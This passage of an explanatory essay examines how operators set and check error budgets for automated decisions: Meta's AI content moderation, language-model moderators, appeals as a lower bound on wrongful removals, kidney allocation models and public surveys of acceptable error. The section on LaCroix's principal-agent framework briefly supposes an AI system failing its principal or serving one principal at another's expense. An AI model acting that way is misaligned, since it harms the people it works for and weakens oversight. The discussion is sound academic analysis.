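In his announcement, Zuckerberg did not say how many missed violations Meta would accept to prevent one wrongful removal. An operator that can't agree on such a ratio can instead cap each kind of error separately and send enough cases to human reviewers to stay within both caps.

Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, try this for hate speech. As in Chow's rule, their system allows posts with low risk scores, flags those with high ones and sends the rest to a reviewer. They chose the two cutoffs to

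$$\text{minimise } P(\text{review}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{allow}\mid\text{hateful})\le 0.05,\quad P(\text{flag}\mid\text{harmless})\le 0.10.$$

The best cutoffs tested on 738 English posts were 0.031 and 0.80, which sent 13.4 per cent of posts to reviewers. The lowest upper cutoff tested was 0.80. Since the system wrongly flagged only 7.3 per cent of harmless posts, a lower one would probably have saved reviewers more time without breaking the cap.

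They then kept the cutoffs fixed and tested 3,017 other posts, each in the original English and in the kind of Tamil-English mix that bilingual people often write online.

| | English | Tamil-English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful posts allowed (cap 5%) | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Harmless posts flagged (cap 10%) | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| Posts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% |

The system treated more than a quarter of the posts differently when only the language changed. The sample is too small to establish that 10.4 per cent is above the cap, but the rise from 6.9 per cent is clear. An operator that checked its caps only on English posts would miss this rise. Software generated the mixed versions and the detector was a small, older model, so a current system might do better.

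A cap that allowed 10 per cent of harmless posts to be wrongly flagged would be far too high for a whole platform. If 10,000 of a million posts broke the rules, the cap would allow 99,000 wrongful flags among the 990,000 harmless ones. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta wrongly removed fewer than one in a thousand of all posts.

### When caps and cost ratios disagree

An operator that uses a cost ratio fixes the cutoffs and lets the error rates vary. If it caps the error rates instead, it moves the cutoffs to stay within the caps. The two methods can give the same decisions until the mix of posts changes.

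Suppose a wrongful removal counts as a loss of 4, a missed violation as 1 and a human review as 0.5, and reviewers are always right. On an ordinary day a platform has 200 posts that each have a 99 per cent chance of breaking the rules, 100 with a 60 per cent chance and 700 with a 5 per cent chance. The policy with the lowest expected loss is to remove the first group, review the second and leave the third up.

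Another platform has the same posts but uses caps. It may leave up at most 15 per cent of violations and wrongly remove at most 2 per cent of harmless posts, and it treats all posts with the same score alike. To do the least reviewing, it makes the same decisions and misses 12 per cent of violations. Now let the mix change:

| | Reviews with cost ratio | Reviews with caps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary day | 100 | 100 |
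| Five times as many posts in the 99% group | 100 | 0 |
| Twice as many posts in the 5% group | 100 | 1,500 |

In the second row, a wave of obvious spam raises the number of violations the platform catches. The platform can now leave the whole 60 per cent group up without review and still miss only 9 per cent of violations, even though the posts in that group are as harmful as they were before the spam arrived.

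In the third row, leaving the 5 per cent group up would mean missing 21 per cent of violations, which is more than the platform with caps is allowed to miss. It therefore has to review all 1,400 posts in the group to find 70 violations. The reviews cost 10 for each violation found, although missing a violation costs only 1.

A cost ratio is the better guide when volumes fluctuate and reviewers are scarce. Caps are easier to explain to the public, and an outsider can check whether the operator kept to them. They also catch changes that a cost ratio would allow, such as a rise in missed violations from 12 to 21 per cent. But a cap gives the operator no reason to reduce errors further once they are below it. An operator could reasonably use a cost ratio to set its cutoffs and treat a breached cap as a warning.

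### Language models that err in opposite directions

Switching models can shift the balance between the two errors even if the policy stays the same. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) asked language models whether to flag each of about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven public safety benchmarks.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% |
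| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10% | 19% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% |

Llama flagged someone's description of coming out to their parents. OLMo let through a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. None of the five models could meet caps of 5 and 10 per cent without human help. Most are small ones from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current moderators.

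The question's format may explain some of the difference. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the direction of error reversed in four of the twelve model-benchmark combinations tested. All four involved Gemma or OLMo.

Hu then compares the models by cost. Let π be the share of content that is harmful and λ the number of wrongful flags that are as bad as one miss. The expected cost per item is

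$$R=(1-\pi)\times\text{wrongful flag rate}+\pi\lambda\times\text{miss rate}.$$

If 5 per cent of content is harmful, the costs are:

| | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| No flags at all | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Hu concludes that OLMo is the best choice when harmful content is rare, while larger penalties for misses favour models that miss less. But when misses and false flags count equally, flagging nothing would give a lower total penalty than using either model, so having the lowest penalty among the models compared doesn't show that a model is worth using.

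Requiring more confidence, as Meta did, helps only if a model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Hu tested this by sending a reviewer the half of the items on which each model was least confident. The error rate on the rest fell from 14 to 4 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 32 to 25 per cent for OLMo. A platform that raised OLMo's threshold would therefore automate far fewer decisions for a modest improvement in accuracy.

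### Successful appeals as a lower bound

An operator that declares an error budget (a maximum share of wrongful decisions, fixed before the results are known) still has to check whether it stayed within that budget. Platforms usually audit a sample of decisions, but the auditors tend to share the system's rulebook and training, so they may repeat its mistakes.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) proposes a check that needs no sample. The paper lists Meta as the authors' only affiliation, but it is purely theoretical and does not test the check on data from Meta or anyone else.

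When a platform looks at the same evidence again and restores a post, it concedes that the removal was wrong. There must therefore be at least as many wrongful removals as successful appeals. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and sets a limit of 3 per cent, or 30,000, on wrongful removals. If it then reverses 47,000 removals on appeal, it has exceeded that limit, even if the other 953,000 were all correct.

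Some reversals may not be real concessions. A reviewer might restore a post out of goodwill, or because the user supplied new information. Write *D* for the number of removals, *R* for the number of reversals, *b* for the budget and ε for the share of reversals that are not real concessions. The platform has missed its budget if

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)R}{D}>b, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \varepsilon<1-\frac{bD}{R}=1-\frac{30{,}000}{47{,}000}\approx 36.2\%.$$

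To escape the conclusion, the platform would have to argue that more than 36.2 per cent of its reversals were not real concessions.

Nobody can estimate the overall error rate from appeals alone, because people who appeal are not typical of everyone whose posts a platform removes. But reversals still give a lower bound on wrongful removals, since the true number is higher if many people with good grounds never appeal. The platform also doesn't need to wait for every appeal. In this example, reversals pass 30,000 after about 64 per cent of appeals have arrived, and later appeals can't reduce the total.

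The argument does rest on several assumptions:

- Every reversal concerns one of the million removals, and the platform counts it only once. Counting all reversals made in a given month would break this, because some would concern earlier removals.
- The second review uses the same evidence, rules and standard of proof as the first. This fails if the platform restores posts on appeal whenever it is in doubt.
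- Reviewers who grant appeals are usually right, with ε covering the exceptions.
- The platform fixed the budget in advance for this batch of removals, rather than as a long-run average or an aspiration.

Agarwal and colleagues expect that when reversals exceed a budget, the first assumption is usually the one that fails. For example, a platform's log of restored posts might mix successful appeals with posts it restored in bulk after a software fault.

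The check can show that a platform exceeded its budget for wrongful removals, but not that it stayed within it. With 20,000 reversals, the platform above might have made 20,000 wrongful removals or 200,000. It could also keep reversals down by refusing more appeals. Meta reported in early 2025 that appeals and restored posts had both fallen. Both would fall if Meta's judgement had improved or if it had removed fewer posts.

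Using AI to decide appeals could have the same effect. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people whose accounts Meta deleted by mistake can often appeal only to more AI. If the second system misapplies the rules in the same way as the first, it will uphold the mistakes and the reversal count will stay low. The protection is also uneven because groups that rarely appeal contribute few reversals. Agarwal and colleagues warn against using the check as evidence of fairness.

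Comparing reversals with the platform's own audit tests the platform's measurement rather than its moderation. Suppose an audit concludes that at most 50,000 removals were wrongful, and the platform raises an alarm if reversals exceed that number. If the platform's decisions get worse, a sound audit will find more mistakes and raise the maximum, so the alarm won't go off. It will go off only if the audit or the records are faulty. Agarwal and colleagues first built this version of the check before realising this.

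User reports give a similar bound on missed violations. Suppose the platform at first leaves up 140,000 posts but removes them after users report them. Even if its other million removals were all correct, it caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violations, or 87.7 per cent, which is below a target of 95 per cent. The million must include every other removal of violating content in the area concerned. Otherwise the calculation omits violations that another system caught and understates the share the platform caught.

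### Accuracy reports without targets in EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. It also calls for them to break down accuracy by official EU language. A 2024 template adds precision, recall (the share of violations the system catches) and an explanation of how the platform calculated each figure.

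Agarwal and colleagues point out that none of this obliges a platform to declare a target in advance. Without a target, nobody can say that a platform reporting 91 per cent precision has failed. Meta's figures for 2026 show that about 9 per cent of removals on Facebook were wrongful, but the law does not require Meta to publish the limit needed to judge whether those were tolerated errors or failures.

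The Act doesn't define accuracy either. A platform may report the share of its decisions that were not overturned on complaint, and it can raise that figure by rejecting more complaints. The appeals check would then be useless, because it would compare the complaint record with itself.

There are enough complaints to make the check worth trying. Agarwal and colleagues cite European Commission figures for the Act's first two years, in which users contested about 165 million moderation decisions and platforms reversed roughly 30 per cent of them. These totals combine many platforms and rules, so they can't show whether any one company met its target. Independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. People choose which disputes to bring, so this is not a general error rate, but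 it suggests that platforms' own reversals miss some wrongful removals.

Under the proposed remedy, a platform would publish an error budget for each combination of policy area, market, language and type of service, along with the date it set that budget. The platform could set a budget so generous that it would never exceed it. To prevent this, Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring the platform to publish the figure it uses internally to set goals, which would work only if someone outside the company could verify that figure.

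Separate budgets would help with problems like the one in Tamil-English posts, but small languages are hard to audit. Suppose the budget for one language is 3 per cent and the true rate of wrongful removals is 5 per cent. An audit of 400 removals would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so it could easily fail to show that the platform had exceeded the limit. The appeals check might still reveal the breach if enough speakers appeal and win.

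## Donor kidneys: ranking patients when supply is fixed

When Meta restores a post, nobody else has to lose theirs. A kidney that goes to one patient can't go to anyone else.

Suppose three donor kidneys become available and ten patients could use them. Seven patients will go without that day, however the hospital ranks them. Better data could help the bank refuse fewer good borrowers, but here it can only change which seven patients miss out. All ten qualify for a transplant, so if we counted wrongful rejections as we did for the bank, the rate would be 70 per cent under every ranking, and limiting it would achieve nothing. The target instead has to specify whom the system may pass over, on what grounds, and when someone may depart from the ranking.

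Ranking also changes what counts as a good prediction. *Paired Recipient-based Evaluation of Survival Prediction for Deceased Donor Kidney Transplants* (2026) proposes testing a model on pairs of people who received kidneys from the same donor, by counting how often it correctly predicts whose transplant will last longer. A model that overestimated how long every transplant would last by two years could get a perfect score on this test, though it would mislead a patient deciding whether to have the operation.

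### Offers out of sequence

About 100,000 people are on the US transplant list at any time, most of them waiting for a kidney, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026). When a donor dies, an organ procurement organisation recovers the kidneys, and a national system produces a "match run", a ranked list of compatible patients. Rank depends mainly on waiting time, but children, patients who are hard to match and those nearby can get priority. The organisation offers the kidney to each patient's transplant centre in turn, and the centre accepts or declines on the patient's behalf. A patient can therefore miss out on a kidney because her surgeons are cautious. ABC News cites a study that found a 16-fold difference between centres in how quickly patients got a kidney.

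The supply of usable kidneys can shrink because they deteriorate while offers move down the list. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) report in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* that nearly 30 per cent of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in 2023 never reached a patient. To avoid this waste, an organisation may abandon the order and offer a kidney to a centre it expects to accept. That centre can then give the kidney to any of its patients. The centres the organisation skips may never learn that the kidney existed.

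Organisations used to depart from the ranked order only rarely when allocating kidneys. In 2024 they did so for 4,595 kidneys, or 22.6 per cent of deceased-donor kidney transplants, according to *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026). For these kidneys, the median position at which organisations abandoned the order fell from 466 in 2020 to 29 in 2024.

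Poor kidneys do not seem to explain the increase. Yu and colleagues examined 4,313 donors who had one kidney transplanted in sequence and the other out of sequence. The in-sequence kidney typically found a taker at position 9. The two groups of recipients differed:

| | In sequence | Out of sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Transplant before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
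| Median time on dialysis, for the others | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |

The researchers found no significant difference in how long the recipients or their transplants survived. However, one kidney can have a defect that its partner lacks, and the registry does not record such defects. The study also covers only transplanted kidneys, so it can't show how many would have gone unused if the organisations had kept to the order.

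The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the transplant system, considers most of these offers violations of policy. HRSA's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* explains that a legal provision on avoiding waste lets transplant centres, but not procurement organisations, choose a different recipient. HRSA's *Staying Compliant* adds that waste has risen along with out-of-sequence offers, and that organisations making more of these offers tend to waste more organs. This doesn't prove that the offers fail to reduce waste, since an organisation with many hard-to-place kidneys would probably have more of both. *Fixing a Mismatch* argues instead that out-of-sequence placement saves usable kidneys and makes moral sense if organisations use it properly.

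### Predicting when to break the order

Each procurement organisation judges for itself when a kidney is at risk. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) calls this threshold "opaque and subjective" and suggests that machine learning could set it. In October 2026, Pollack and colleagues tried this for kidneys.

Their models use information about the donor to predict whether a kidney will be accepted within the first 100 places on the match run. They chose 100 because about 90 per cent of accepted kidneys had been accepted by that point. A kidney that had not been accepted by then had a 58 per cent chance of being discarded, compared with 20 per cent at the start.

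The data cover 143,821 kidneys from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025. The researchers left out the pandemic years and any donor with a recorded out-of-sequence attempt. They kept 21,574 kidneys for the final test, of which 65.5 per cent had been accepted within 100 places.

The system can make two mistakes. Keeping a kidney in sequence when none of the first 100 places will take it costs 1, because the kidney may go to waste. Taking a kidney out of sequence when one of them would have accepted it costs β. This is the cost ratio again, and by the same reasoning as for the bank, a kidney should leave the sequence if its chance of early acceptance is below 1/(1 + β). The researchers tested seven values:

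| β | Threshold | Kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91% | Leaves the sequence |
| 0.25 | 80% | Leaves |
| 0.5 | 67% | Leaves |
| 1 | 50% | Stays |
| 2 | 33% | Stays |
| 4 | 20% | Stays |
| 9 | 10% | Stays |

Pollack and colleagues give their main results for β = 0.5, which treats one kidney at risk as equal in harm to two unnecessary departures from the order. With this weighting, someone without a model would send every kidney out of sequence, because the average test kidney had a 65.5 per cent chance of early acceptance, just below the 66.7 per cent threshold for keeping to the order.

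### When the kidney system defers

The system uses two models that people can inspect. One is a single decision tree, and the other is a set of 80 rules taken from a larger collection of trees. Each gives a 99 per cent confidence interval for a kidney's chance of early acceptance, and it recommends an action only if the whole interval is on one side of the threshold. The system acts if both models recommend the same thing, or if one makes a recommendation and the other abstains. It defers if both abstain or if they disagree. Three examples at β = 0.5 show how this works:

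| Decision tree | Rule set | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3–7% | 2–6% | Leaves the sequence |
| 56–79% | 79–88% | Stays |
| 49–71% | No rule applies | Deferred |

This method sends a case for review only when uncertainty about the estimate could change the decision, so it will decide automatically on a kidney with a 60 per cent chance if the interval is narrow enough. Unlike Chow's rule, it doesn't assign a penalty to review.

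At β = 0.5 the system made the decision for 93.5 per cent of the test kidneys and deferred the other 6.5 per cent. A more complex model, XGBoost, handled the deferred cases in place of a human reviewer, so the test gives little evidence of how well the system would work with people.

The system's decisions were right for 85 per cent of kidneys when both models recommended the same action, but for only 57 to 61 per cent when one of them abstained. XGBoost also performed poorly on that second group, though less so. Deferring every kidney in that group would have raised the deferral rate to 20.6 per cent and, with XGBoost as the reviewer, cut the average cost per kidney from 0.143 to 0.135.

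### Results and the choice of β

The published error rates imply that at β = 0.5 the system would have taken about 8,000 of the 21,574 test kidneys (37 per cent) out of sequence. About 2,400 of those would have been accepted early in the normal order. The 37 per cent share is larger than the 22.6 per cent out-of-sequence share of transplants that alarmed regulators in 2024, although the two figures cover different sets of kidneys.

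In return, the system flagged 1,920 of 2,738 discarded kidneys (70 per cent) that scored below 85 per cent on a standard risk index and so were probably usable. Pollack and colleagues estimate that about 3,700 kidneys a year could be candidates for faster placement and potentially saved. That is an upper limit, because somebody must still accept each flagged kidney. The study left out donors with out-of-sequence attempts, so its data can't show how often such an attempt succeeds. About a fifth of the test kidneys that nobody in the first 100 places accepted were not wasted, because somebody further down the list took them.

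Raising β makes the system break the order less often but miss more kidneys at risk. Across the range, the machine-learning models did better than a rule based on the risk index alone, and the more complex ones generally offered a better trade-off. The system had to defer most often near β = 1, probably in part because the threshold there is 50 per cent, where confidence intervals for a proportion are widest.

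The models also learn what surgeons have accepted, which may differ from what would help patients. To look for outdated habits, the researchers had an AI agent compare 113 of the rules with medical literature. It suggested keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight. Six of those eight concerned signs of acute kidney injury in the donor, which recent studies suggest does not necessarily shorten the life of a transplant. But reversing these rules helps only if surgeons also start accepting such kidneys. If surgeons keep refusing them, offering the kidneys in sequence may waste them, even if the refusals are mistaken.

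### Who bears each error

If the system takes a kidney out of sequence unnecessarily, the patient near the top of the list whose surgeons would have accepted it loses out. The number of transplants stays the same because somebody else gets the kidney. If the system keeps a kidney in sequence until it spoils, the patient who would have received it through a faster offer loses out. Only the skipped patient can be identified, from her place on the match run, even if nobody tells her what happened.

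If only the number of transplants mattered, β would be zero and every kidney would go straight to a centre likely to accept it. A positive β reflects the value of keeping to the order, including any greater need or longer wait among the people at the top. Using one value for every kidney is crude because being skipped hurts some patients much more than others. For someone whose health is failing, the next kidney may come too late. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* tests whether transplant centres skip patients they judge would do better to wait for another kidney.

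Pollack and colleagues' system also determines only whether a kidney leaves the sequence, not who gets it. Used alone, it could continue the pattern that Yu and colleagues found, in which out-of-sequence kidneys went more often to people with private insurance and less time on dialysis. To avoid this, the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the allocation rules, has discussed letting several centres assess a hard-to-place kidney at the same time, while the match run still determines which of their patients receives it. This was only a concept in January 2026 (OPTN, 2026).

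### Weights drawn from public judgements

Somebody also has to choose the criteria for ranking patients. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public about these criteria. In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible living donor swap donors. For example, a patient with blood type A whose donor is type B can swap with a type B patient whose donor is type A. If two such type B patients are waiting for the same swap, only one can be matched, and the standard algorithm picks between them arbitrarily.

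The researchers first asked 100 people which characteristics a kidney policy should and should not consider. The most popular were age, health-related behaviour and general health. They then described eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people each chose between the two patients in every pair, for a total of 8,092 comparisons.

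To turn the choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient *i* a score *pᵢ* such that

$$P(i\text{ chosen over }j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}.$$

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1. An otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts that people would choose the healthy patient over this one 81 per cent of the time (1/1.236). The 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer scored 0.003.

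These scores measure how often people agree, not how much more one life matters than another. Nobody had compared two patients of one kind with three of another, either. The researchers therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients it can match, then uses the scores to choose among the solutions that match that many.

In 20 simulations of five years of daily matching, both algorithms matched about 61.7 per cent of patients overall. The standard algorithm matched every type of patient at about that rate. The new one, which used the ranking only to break ties, matched the highest-ranked type nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked. Almost all the change was among patient-donor pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

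The order of the weights affected the matches, but their exact values hardly did. When the researchers replaced the weights with evenly spaced ones from 0.993 to 1, in the same order, the matches were very similar. That order ranked a 30-year-old heavy drinker in otherwise good health below a light drinker of the same age with a history of cancer.

Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using these weights on real patients. The participants came from an online labour platform and received no medical advice, and the first survey mentioned age as an example, which probably made people more likely to name it. The researchers also chose to include only the three most popular characteristics in the second survey, which left out dependants even though more people wanted to count them than to ignore them (18 against 5). Whether the public should set such weights at all is disputed (see "Who decides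 what loss is acceptable, and whether any is").

### Lotteries among close candidates

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue that always choosing the higher-ranked patient can be unfair, even if the ranking is reasonable. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, something a person is owed as a matter of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a lottery at least gives each of them a chance. Broome thinks it implausible that a patient whose claim is only slightly weaker should have no chance, so he proposes a lottery in which stronger claims get better odds.

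Suppose one patient would have a 51 per cent chance of surviving with the kidney and another a 49 per cent chance. A ranking gives the kidney to the first patient every time, while a lottery weighted by those chances gives it to her 51 per cent of the time.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can itself be very unfair. In Jain and colleagues' version of his objection, a patient with a 1 per cent chance of survival wins the kidney over a patient with a 99 per cent chance. Across 1,000 kidneys, the weaker candidate in such a lottery would win ten times on average, and each win would reduce the expected number of survivors by 0.98. If the chances were 51 and 49 per cent, the weaker candidate would win 490 times, with a reduction of 0.02 each time. In both cases, 9.8 fewer patients would be expected to survive than if the stronger candidate always received the kidney.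 Hooker's objection is therefore about what happens to the strong candidate who loses, not about the average result.

Jain and colleagues respond by limiting the lottery to candidates near the cutoff. With ten kidneys and forty patients, for example, the top five patients might each receive a kidney automatically, the next ten might enter a weighted lottery for the other five, and the remaining twenty-five would receive none.

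They also argue that the scores are uncertain. When retrained models disagree about someone, Cooper and colleagues would abstain (see "Workday"), but Jain and colleagues would hold a lottery. They retrain a model 11 times on different samples, give a place to anyone who is selected every time, and give the others odds based on how often they are selected.

They tested this on Swiss unemployment records, not on kidneys. The aim was to help the quarter of people most likely to stay out of work for at least a year. With one type of model, choosing the people with the highest scores was right for 64.3 per cent of those selected. The lottery allocated about a third of the places at random and was right for 64.1 per cent. Randomising the same share near the cutoff, without considering how much the models disagreed, lowered the figure to 63.7 per cent.

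One objection to a lottery is that it throws away information. Jain and colleagues reply that satisfying claims can be part of what we want to maximise, and that the apparent loss may be "illusory" because the scores are not precise enough to show a real difference. The second reply goes too far. Suppose the survival estimates of 51 and 49 per cent each have a typical error of 5 percentage points, and we know nothing else about the patients. The higher-scored patient is still the better candidate about 61 per cent of the time, so the score is more accurate than a coin toss even though it is too imprecise to settle who is better. The loss is illusory only if small differences in score carry no information, or misleading information. Otherwise the case for a lottery depends on thinking that a fair chance is worth a small loss, which Jain and colleagues' Swiss results make easier to accept.

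The case for a partial lottery is stronger when many decision-makers use similar scores. In Jain and colleagues' simulations with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery that lowered expected utility by 2 per cent cut the share of people rejected by everyone by more than 20 per cent. Such a lottery could get an interview for job applicants whom a shared tool always places just below the cutoff. Kidney patients already have some protection against repeated rejection, because rank depends mainly on waiting time. A patient passed over today generally moves up the list, although an out-of-sequence offer can take that protection away.

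## Who decides what loss is acceptable, and whether any is

The kidney researchers asked the public for its judgements but used them only to break ties. Other researchers have asked people directly which faults they would accept in automated systems for loans, jobs and prison sentences.

### What people say they would accept

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific. Each participant read about a decision on a person's mortgage rate, job application, health insurance premium or prison sentence. Participants first rated how acceptable it would be for an employee, and for an AI system, to assess that person's risk. About half of them then chose between more accuracy and less bias.

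| Decision | Accept assessment by an employee | Accept assessment by AI | Chose accuracy over less bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% | 75% |
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% | 68% |
| Insurance | 49% | 48% | 78% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% | 80% |

The preference for human assessment was statistically significant everywhere except in insurance.

To make bias concrete, the researchers had the system favour brunettes. In the hiring scenario, participants could choose a system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct, one that favoured nobody but was highly incorrect, or either of two compromises, with no neutral answer available. The last column counts everyone who chose one of the two more accurate options. Roughly 100 people answered this question in each scenario, so each figure could easily be off by 9 percentage points. The researchers found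 no significant difference between the scenarios.

Other choices did depend on the scenario. In one, participants chose between reducing bias and preventing a privacy leak that would let employees work out whose sensitive records had trained the system. In the hiring scenario 76 per cent put reducing bias first, while in the mortgage scenario 60 per cent put privacy first. The sensitive records concerned criminal convictions in hiring and minority status in mortgages, and some participants thought employers should know about convictions anyway.

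The figures probably overstate how much discrimination people would accept. Favouring brunettes has none of the history of favouring white applicants, and the researchers deliberately avoided harsher words than "favors". If there is only one job, favouring a brunette means rejecting somebody else, yet some participants thought it better to favour one group than to marginalise another.

The survey also leaves out the choice a lender has to make between wrongly rejecting some applicants and approving others who should have been rejected. Either error would be an "incorrect" result, so a participant's preference for accuracy doesn't show which one she would rather avoid.

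### Working out a cost ratio from comparisons

Few people could name their cost ratio if asked, but their choices between policies can reveal it. The bank's thousand applicants give three policies to compare:

| Policy | Wrongful rejections | Missed rejections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse above 9.1% risk | 220 | 20 |
| Refuse above 28.6% risk | 50 | 50 |
| Approve everyone | 0 | 100 |

Someone who prefers the second policy to the first accepts 30 more missed rejections to avoid 170 wrongful ones, so her cost ratio is above 30/170, or 0.18. If she also prefers the second policy to approving everyone, she accepts 50 wrongful rejections to avoid 50 missed ones, so her ratio is below 1. By the lender's formula, her threshold is between 15 and 50 per cent. Asking whether she would approve 100 people who each have a 30 per cent risk of default would narrow the range. If she would, she accepts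 30 defaults to avoid 70 wrongful rejections, so her threshold is at least 30 per cent.

This works only if she answers consistently and considers all errors of the same kind equally bad. Her answers may also depend on whether the question mentions how a refusal harms the applicant or only how much a default costs the bank.

### What a survey can justify

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) distinguishes between power that people believe is justified and power that actually is. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, for example, all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. By this argument, even if a large survey found that most people's cost ratio for loans was about a half, a bank could not justify its threshold just by pointing to the survey.

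Stone and Mittelstadt think public beliefs about automated systems are especially unreliable, because the systems look objective, companies often keep them secret, and people stop questioning what they use every day. One participant in Bosri and colleagues' survey wrote that AI "is not racist" and would treat everyone equally.

Surveys are still useful because an operator that loses public support may have to change its practices. A survey of rejected applicants could also estimate how much a refusal harms them, which the bank's accounts omit. But a majority's willingness to accept errors is a poor justification for errors that fall mostly on a minority. In the prison scenario, participants from minority groups were less willing than others to accept an automated assessment. That was one of two significant differences in 24 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one, so it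 is unclear whether the people most exposed to errors think differently.

### Whose interests the target should serve

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) borrows a framework from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent, as shareholders do to a manager. When the agent is an AI system, it can fail its principal because its formal objective is wrong or because the principal can't see what it is doing. It can also serve one principal at another's expense, since developers, customers and the people affected want different things. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost".

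One answer is that the target should serve the operator, within the law. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that lenders and employers need no further justification for powers the law already gives them. But an operator does not pay for all of its errors. For instance, the policy that was cheapest for the bank cost wrongly refused applicants 330,000 dollars, which was not counted among the bank's costs.

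A target that served only the applicants would err in the other direction. In the example used to measure harm, borrowing benefited applicants on average up to a default risk of 33 per cent. At that risk the bank loses about 1,333 dollars per loan, so it could not lend on those terms for long. Decision subjects' interests can also conflict, as when kidney patients compete for the same organs.

LaCroix favours a negotiated answer, in which institutions keep revising the objectives and affected communities can contest them. The framework helps diagnose disagreements but includes no procedure for settling them.

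Agreeing on a policy may be easier than agreeing on values, though. Suppose the parties can't agree how much a dollar lost by a wrongly refused applicant should count, compared with a dollar lost by the bank. At any figure between 26 cents and 3 dollars, the best policy for the thousand applicants is to refuse only the riskiest band. A bank and a consumer group could both accept that policy while still disagreeing about the figure. This is so easy only because the example has just four bands. With finer scores, 26 cents would imply a threshold of about 15 per cent and 3 dollars a threshold of 50 per cent, and the parties would have to bargain over every applicant between those thresholds.

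### Errors that the public cannot see

An operator that delegates decisions to a system may not know which errors it is accepting. For example, an employer might reword a language model's instructions without knowing that the change makes the model abstain more often. In LaCroix's terms, the employer is then a principal that lacks information about its agent, the model.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat the public as the principal and the operator as its agent, because laws such as those against discrimination give lenders and employers duties to the public. The operator knows how the system works, while the public usually sees only the decisions. This lets the operator spend too little on accuracy, or concentrate on avoiding the errors that people will blame it for. For example, a cautious lender may turn away many people who would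 have repaid, because its managers notice defaults but not wrongful rejections.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that publishing error rates would not help applicants cheat or competitors copy the system, two objections operators often raise against disclosure. They would require operators in important fields to publish the rates of both kinds of error for each group, since an average can hide a large gap. A large imbalance, either between the two errors or between groups, would oblige the operator to disclose more unless it could justify the imbalance. An imbalance between the two errors could sometimes be justified. Criminal courts are supposed to let ten guilty people go rather than punish one innocent person, and wrongly denying a family food stamps is probably worse than giving them to a family that doesn't need them.

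The proposal needs a clearer definition of balance, however. A bank that refuses only the riskiest band wrongly rejects 50 good borrowers and wrongly approves 50 defaulters, which looks balanced. But it has rejected 6 per cent of the good borrowers and approved 50 per cent of the defaulters, which looks very lenient. The counts match while the percentages differ because few applicants default. Unequal rates between groups are also a weaker warning sign than Cofone and Strandburg suggest, since even an accurate score tends to produce them when base rates differ. They are a good reason to question the operator, but not strong evidence of wrongdoing. A lender would also have to estimate its wrongful rejections.

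### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it requires the provider of such a system to state its accuracy in the instructions for use and to design it so that people can oversee it. The Act covers providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

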